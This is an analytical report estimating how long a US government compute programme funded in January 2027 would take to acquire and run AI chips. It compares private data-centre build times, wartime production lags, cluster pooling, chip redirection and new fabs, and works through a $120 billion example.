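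Even close observers expect these sites to be ready earlier than they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, at 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on projections. It expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Epoch's later figures, converted using its own ratios between computing power and total power, imply that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt around March and Colossus 2 between April and June. Abilene needed its seventh building, which Epoch dates to about November. The three sites slipped two to four months from Epoch's forecasts, while El Capitan was 19 months late.

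### What the short figures leave out

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, cite xAI's four months as evidence that a government-backed project could speed up construction, and add that 16 months for a similar site usually counts as very impressive. The four months run from the first visible work in April 2024 to 2 September, so they exclude what xAI did before April and what it had not finished by September.

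The building came first. xAI moved into a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, so it needed no new walls or roof. For Colossus 2 it bought a warehouse, and builders prepared land beside it. In most American markets, the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months, according to Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*

xAI also could not have waited until the site was ready to order its chips. Epoch puts the lead time for buying chips worth up to $1 billion at about half a year, longer than the whole construction period, and Colossus 1 had cost an estimated $5.3 billion by September 2024. Press reports in June 2024 said that Musk had Nvidia send his other companies 12,000 chips reserved for Tesla, his car maker. A government that had not already ordered chips would have to wait or move ahead of other buyers, as the American government did when it used its priority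 rating to get mine-resistant vehicles.

Getting power took the most improvisation. Lovely cites an estimate from the property company JLL that the average wait for power in the United States is four years. xAI avoided the wait by bringing in mobile gas generators, and the cluster started up four months after the first of them arrived, according to Cleanview. The city utility was supplying 150 megawatts by May 2025, and xAI had asked for another 150. For Colossus 2, the company bought a former power station just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval for its turbines sooner. At Abilene, a 200-megawatt substation had stood since 2022 and could supply the first two buildings. A grid connection is the longest job on the critical path, in the sense used in the earlier aircraft-plant example, and these firms shortened the path by finding a temporary substitute.

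The first date of operation may also overstate how quickly the site reached full capacity. In September 2024 some industry experts doubted that xAI had enough power or skill to run all 100,000 chips together, and the company did so only later that month, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone*. Capacity can also fall. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 1 dropped from 276,000 units to 209,000 in September 2025, when workers removed some cooling machines, and recovered in November.

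The private and public lags also start at different points. The public ones start with a contract or a vote, while the private ones start when builders appear on the site, after the company has raised money, chosen land and negotiated for power. The starting point matters even within one project. For Amazon's site, DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024, seven months after the land clearing that Epoch observed, and reports seven buildings running seven months after construction began. Stargate, the $500 billion venture behind Abilene, was announced at the White House in January 2025, eight months after work on the site had begun. Counting from the announcement would give a lag of eight months for the first building instead of 16.

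El Capitan took only 17 months from the start of the machine's construction, in May 2023, to acceptance. The first building at Abilene took about as long, although it draws three times as much power. Most of the public project's extra time came from the competition, the wait for a new chip and the dependence on yearly budgets.

The next private sites will probably be slower than xAI's. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, generally takes two to three years. Abilene, at about $31 billion, fits that estimate, but xAI's Colossus 2, with $36 billion of equipment, took only 16 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five large American Stargate sites besides Abilene that started between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, and projects that all five will be complete at the end of 2028, after roughly 33 to 39 months. At least three of Stargate's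 seven sites will burn natural gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

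## What do these lags imply for a state-funded compute programme?

If Congress voted a large sum for AI compute in January 2027 and the programme followed the course of American aircraft production after May 1940, monthly chip deliveries would reach 10 percent of their peak in September 2027, half in July 2029 and the peak in November 2030. An estimate based on the ways a government can get compute today gives dates about a year earlier. In its middle case, a $120 billion programme has all of its own machines running in November 2029, with a range from July 2028 to August 2031. A government could also rent or take over existing clusters and have them working within months, whereas in 1940 there was no large stock of finished bombers for Roosevelt to rent.

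### The wartime lags applied to January 2027

| Case | 10% of peak deliveries | Half | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-resistant vehicles, from approval | June 2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| Aircraft, from Pearl Harbor | Already passed | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| Liberty ships, from the announcement | February 2028 | September 2028 | May 2029 |
| Cartridges, from June 1940 | August 2028 | April 2029 | February 2030 |
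| Aircraft, from May 1940 | September 2027 | July 2029 | November 2030 |
| B-29, from May 1940 | September 2030 | August 2031 | March 2032 |

The two aircraft rows differ by 19 months in the lag to peak output, because by Pearl Harbor the factories had already been receiving large orders for a year and a half. AI companies have placed very large orders for chips since 2023, so the industry that would receive the state's money looks more like the aircraft industry of December 1941 than that of early 1940.

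The B-29 row applies when a government orders a computer built around an unfinished chip. The Department of Energy bought El Capitan that way, and the computer took about as long as the B-29. The row for mine-resistant vehicles applies only if the order is modest and the product is already on sale.

The next table adds up deliveries along the aircraft path, with chips in place of aircraft.

| Date | Months after the vote | Monthly deliveries, share of peak | Delivered so far, share of the total at the peak |
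|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 8 | 11% | 3% |
| January 2029 | 24 | 43% | 22% |
| July 2029 | 30 | 53% | 36% |
| December 2029 | 35 | 70% | 52% |
| June 2030 | 41 | 91% | 76% |
| November 2030 | 46 | 100% | 100% |

When monthly deliveries pass half of their peak, the programme has received about a third of the chips it will own at the peak. Half of that final total arrives in the last eleven months. The total equals about 20 months of deliveries at the peak rate, so a programme that wanted two million chips by then would have to receive about 100,000 a month at the end.

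Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use. With that delay added, half of the compute would be running between March and June 2030, and all of it between February and May 2031.

### Pooling clusters that already run

These dates assume that the state has to wait for new machines, but it could begin with existing ones. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues through 2026, about 42 million will be running in January 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chips* places 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States, and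 at that share about 30 million of the 42 million would be there. Both projections are rough.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a government would have to persuade or compel only a handful of owners. A data centre can also change users without its chips being moved. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. No government has pooled compute on a national scale, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. Three months seems possible if the owners are willing, and a year is more likely if they go to court.

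Pooling could give a single user much more compute. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. A government with all the AI compute in the United States would have had five to seven times as much as OpenAI. Berg and Ho had estimated a factor of four to five in 2025 and judged that pooling alone would bring the growth of the largest AI training runs forward by about a year. The factor and the one-year gain are consistent, because OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold a year.

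But pooling adds no compute to the country. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements on its sites. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A government that took all of this compute would shut down services that millions of people and firms pay for. It would also have to run software on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which need different code, at sites hundreds of miles apart. Outsiders don't know exactly who uses which chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five developers.

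Most other states have much less compute to pool. About 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 went to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The advantage of pooling compute may also shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. If that happened, a state that then pooled American compute would gain little over the largest companies.

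### Redirecting chips already in production

A government can also take other buyers' places in the queue, as the Pentagon did with its priority rating for mine-resistant vehicles. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic die, the part of an AI chip that does the calculations, about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and package it with its memory about 8 weeks before. So the state could receive its first chips about two months after taking over an order already in packaging, or about four months if the order starts from a blank wafer. Installation then takes one or two quarters, though the cloud company CoreWeave cut its own from about three months to a few weeks during 2025.

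Redirection changes who gets the chips but adds very few to the total. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the logic die. With the rest, they could have made only about a tenth more chips. They used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production, so the supply of dies was not the limit. During 2025 packaging became easier to get and memory became the bottleneck, according to Epoch AI.

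A state also has limited legal power over foreign suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. An American priority rating would bind Nvidia as the seller, but the US government could not use it to directly order a factory in Taiwan to start more wafers.

### Building data centres and their power

The recent private sites needed 4 to 16 months for a first large block and 16 to 39 months for full capacity, counting the projected Stargate sites. A public buyer has to add the time between the vote and the first day of work. Contracting took five months for army aircraft in 1940 and 16 months for JUPITER.

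Power is the part most likely to hold up a very large site. An earlier Epoch AI study found that power plants larger than 3 gigawatts had taken around five years. Berg and Ho expect a determined government to move faster, noting that energy companies planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027 that nobody had planned in 2021. They estimate that enough gas capacity for a national project would cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the price of the chips, so the state could pay a large premium for speed. It could also use the Defense Production Act to get its turbines ahead of other orders, or requisition power from plants near sites such as Abilene.

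### Building chip factories

New chip factories would open too late to supply the first three years of a programme. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment affects the economy, relies on a study by VerWey, which found that 635 chip factories begun between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. TSMC's chief executive gives two to three years, according to the podcast SuperDataScience, and recent plants in the United States took three to four years. Funding can add to the delay. The first final award under the CHIPS Act came 25 months after it became law.

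After a factory opens, its first wafers need about four months to become finished chips, and the chips need another three to six months to start running in a data centre. If construction started within six months of the vote and went as fast as the best regional average, the first compute would arrive in September 2029. If everything took as long as in the slow American cases, it would arrive at the end of 2033.

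Expanding packaging is quicker. Analysts put TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Money voted in January 2027 could therefore raise the supply of packaged chips during 2028, if memory makers kept pace.

How much chip manufacturing could grow in the long run is disputed. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave a 46 percent chance that the world would massively scale up chips and power by 2043, assuming that earlier steps towards human-level AI had succeeded. They thought the expansion would be easy if human-level AI needed about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. AI chips took roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025 (12 percent of about 3.3 million), which is above the first figure but far below the second.

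| Source of compute | Time to start after the vote | Time from start to running | Running after a vote in January 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling existing clusters | 3 to 12 months | None | April 2027 to January 2028 | A guess, from private rentals |
| Redirecting chips in production | 2 to 8 months | 5 to 10 months | August 2027 to July 2028 | Epoch AI on manufacturing, Epoch AI on installation |
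| New data centres, first block | 2 to 16 months | 8 to 16 months | November 2027 to September 2029 | Private sites, JUPITER |
| New data centres, full capacity | 2 to 16 months | 16 to 39 months | July 2028 to August 2031 | Private sites, JUPITER |
| New chip factories, first chips | 6 to 25 months | 26 to 58 months | September 2029 to December 2033 | *GATE*, CHIPS Act plants |

### A worked example

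Suppose the January 2027 vote provides $120 billion in a single appropriation. That is about 0.4 percent of American GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year. The government spends $20 billion on renting existing clusters for two years, $40 billion on chips already in production, and $60 billion on new sites and the chips for them. The chips already in production go into halls that private firms have nearly finished and agree to give up. The government spends nothing on factories because they would yield no compute in this period.

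The prices come from actual projects. According to Epoch AI, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each including the building. Abilene cost about $31,000 each. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which would cut Abilene's price to about $24,000 after one year.

The middle case assumes a rent of $20,000 a year per H100-equivalent. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about $16,000 for each of the roughly one million it had on average, and rents have since risen by about 30 percent. The low case assumes $50,000, the most that Anthropic's lease could imply if it covered only Colossus 1.

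| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip with its building | $50,000 | $31,000 | $24,000 |
| Rent for a year | $50,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Rented capacity, for two years | 0.2 million from January 2028 | 0.5 million from July 2027 | 0.6 million from April 2027 |
| Redirected chips | 0.8 million by July 2028 | 1.3 million by January 2028 | 1.7 million by August 2027 |
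| New sites, from first block to full capacity | 1.2 million, September 2029 to August 2031 | 1.9 million, October 2028 to November 2029 | 2.5 million, November 2027 to July 2028 |

The low and high dates are the ends of the ranges in the table of sources. In the middle case, redirected chips take 12 months, with three for contracts, four for manufacture and five for installation. A new site takes five months to contract and then follows Abilene's schedule, with its first block after 16 months and full capacity after 29. The first block is an eighth of the total, as at Abilene, and the rest is added at a steady rate.

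| H100-equivalents, millions | Low, running | Middle, running | High, running | Aircraft path to the middle case's total, delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| January 2029 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| January 2030 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| January 2032 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Compute in the high case falls after January 2029 because the rental contracts end. Excluding rented machines, the middle case has half its compute running in November 2028 and all of it in November 2029. The aircraft path delivers half in December 2029 and all in November 2030, so the two methods differ by about a year. If the government couldn't redirect any chips and put the whole $100 billion into new sites, half would be running about five months later than in the middle case, but the final date would not change. The low case finishes last of all, because a government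 that takes 16 months to sign a contract loses the whole advantage of buying an existing product.

At Abilene's rate, the new sites in the middle case would need about 1.6 gigawatts for computing equipment alone. At the Indiana site's rate, they would need 3 gigawatts in total. Hardware failures could also reduce the stock. In *GATE*, Epoch AI assumes that 30 percent of compute is lost each year, based on failures among the Titan supercomputer's 18,688 graphics chips between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, the middle case would have only about 2.2 million H100-equivalents left in January 2030. However, in *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI treats most chips sold in 2023 or earlier as probably still in service.

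At these prices, $120 billion would give the state less than half as much compute in 2030 as OpenAI probably has now. The company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects that to grow about fourfold in 2026, to nearly 7 million.

### Epoch's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho considered a larger project in July 2025. It would spend about $244 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP, the share that NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme. They calculate how many operations it could put into a single training run, the process that produces an AI model:

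0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹.

The 0.8 is the share of the money that goes to hardware. The bracket adds up three years of spending, with chips 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The next number is the operations per second a dollar buys, and the 2 is there because chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The chips then run for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

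They make a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales, which gives the United States 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They write that this is enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Applying the 40 percent from the first calculation gives about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. By the same formula, the 3.2 million H100-equivalents in the worked example could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth as many.

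Berg and Ho observe that the $244 billion a year matches what American companies would spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway, so it would not be additional spending. The two years therefore come from giving one project the compute that many companies would otherwise divide, and using it for a single run.

The industry has since grown faster than projected, and the 27 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2027 are probably already running in the United States. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, American data centres will have nearly 80 million by then, and a government that pooled half of them could reach 2 × 10²⁹ without buying any chips. But growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI finds some sign of a slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

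Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They put the need at 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million H100-equivalents, but Abilene needs about 0.8 gigawatts for one million, before cooling. The main reason is that they multiply the power by the same 40 percent they use for speed. A chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed usually still draws most of its rated power, and the power supply has to cover the maximum. Without that factor the requirement is 18.5 gigawatts, twice the new gas capacity they cite for 2027. They calculate that enlarging Abilene to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity, and that enlarging Homer City, a planned site in Pennsylvania, would take about 6 percent of that state's. At 18.5 gigawatts the shares are about 10 and 29 percent. Spreading the run over many sites would avoid concentrating the power demand but would not reduce the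 total.

Berg and Ho mention other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan, which might itself prompt a national project, could cut off the supply of chips. Developers also have to run many smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra money does little to speed up experiments that must be run in sequence. Their account leaves out the price increases that so much new demand would cause.

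### GATE and the cost of haste

Those price increases are the subject of the compute equation in *GATE*. Its adjustment time of two years, with a range of one to four, is easy to mistake for a lag between payment and delivery. In the model, money turns into compute at once, but at a price that rises steeply when the stock grows quickly. Let g be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a the adjustment time in years and χ an exponent, set at 4. Buyers then pay the ordinary price multiplied by

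((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g).

| Compute added in a year, share of existing stock | Price multiple, a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 100% | 3.8 | 10 | 39 |

Epoch AI set the adjustment time at two years because VerWey's factories took just under that long, and the exponent at 4 because the supply chain depends on specialised machines and materials. But the model does not fit what happened in 2025. The stock tripled that year, which means additions at a steady rate of about 110 percent of the stock a year. With the default settings, buyers would have paid about twelve times the ordinary price, and even with an adjustment time of one year they would have paid about four times. They paid far less, since the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by only about 70 percent.

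The chip industry could triple the stock because its customers had ordered well ahead and suppliers had been expanding for two years. A sudden state programme would be an unexpected increase on top of those plans, and the two-year figure is more useful for that case. If that is right, a government would pay a premium to get its compute within a year and much less if it could wait until the third year.

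### Idle workers and plant in 1940

The wartime lags may underestimate how long a compute programme would take, because American industry had room to expand in 1940. By the usual estimates about one worker in seven was unemployed, and many factories were running below capacity. The economy of 2026 has no comparable slack in the trades that data centres and chip factories need, as TSMC found in Arizona.

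The objection is partly right about construction and power, but idle workers alone do not explain the wartime speed. Aircraft output rose most in 1943, when unemployment had almost disappeared. A data centre also needs far less labour for its cost than an aircraft programme did, because most of the money goes on chips and other equipment. Shortages of memory and grid connections now limit compute, and they would persist even with high unemployment.

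### Factories to convert

Critics of the wartime analogy can point out that arms makers could take over car plants in 1942, whereas no similar industry is available to convert to making AI chips. This is true of packaging and high-bandwidth memory, where AI already uses almost all of the supply.

In advanced logic, by contrast, the government could convert civilian capacity. About 88 percent of advanced logic went to products other than AI chips in 2025, mainly chips for phones and computers, and a factory can switch a production line between designs for the same process much more easily than Ford could switch from cars to bombers. But the extra dies would be of little use until packaging and memory caught up.

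A running data centre is a closer parallel to the car plants. A cluster that ranks advertisements can start on the state's work after a change of software, without new tooling or a new workforce. Converting compute is therefore quicker than converting factories to make weapons was, and the limit on it is political.

### An industry already at full stretch

The most serious objection is that state money may add little compute. When Congress voted funds for aircraft in 1940, private demand was small, so nearly all of the state's orders were additional. AI companies and their suppliers, by contrast, will spend close to $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 percent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. If suppliers are already selling everything they can make, a state order mostly displaces a private one. As a rough guide, under the default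 settings of *GATE* and if the stock grows as fast as in 2025, a 25 percent increase in spending buys only about 8 percent more compute, and the rest goes on higher prices.

If the state wants machines under its own control, displacing other buyers helps, because the state receives chips that are already scheduled for production. The worked example relies on this for its redirected chips. If the state wants the country to have more compute, most of the early spending would be wasted, and only money that leads suppliers to build new packaging, memory and power capacity would add to the total. Memory makers may hesitate to build for a boom that could end, but a multi-year government purchase commitment could persuade them, following the example of the early French and British aircraft orders. Any effect would take until at least 2028 to appear.

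Private growth also makes each month of delay more damaging than it was for bombers. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a state site planned in January 2027 to match the record and finished 34 months later would have about a thirtieth of the capacity of the largest site by then. The trend is very unlikely to last, since it would put more than 30 million H100-equivalents at one site. But even if the record doubled only every 14 months, the state site would open with about a fifth of the record capacity. An official who wants to lead the field in 2029 therefore has to order a site as large as private firms will have built by then, or pool the capacity of those firms.
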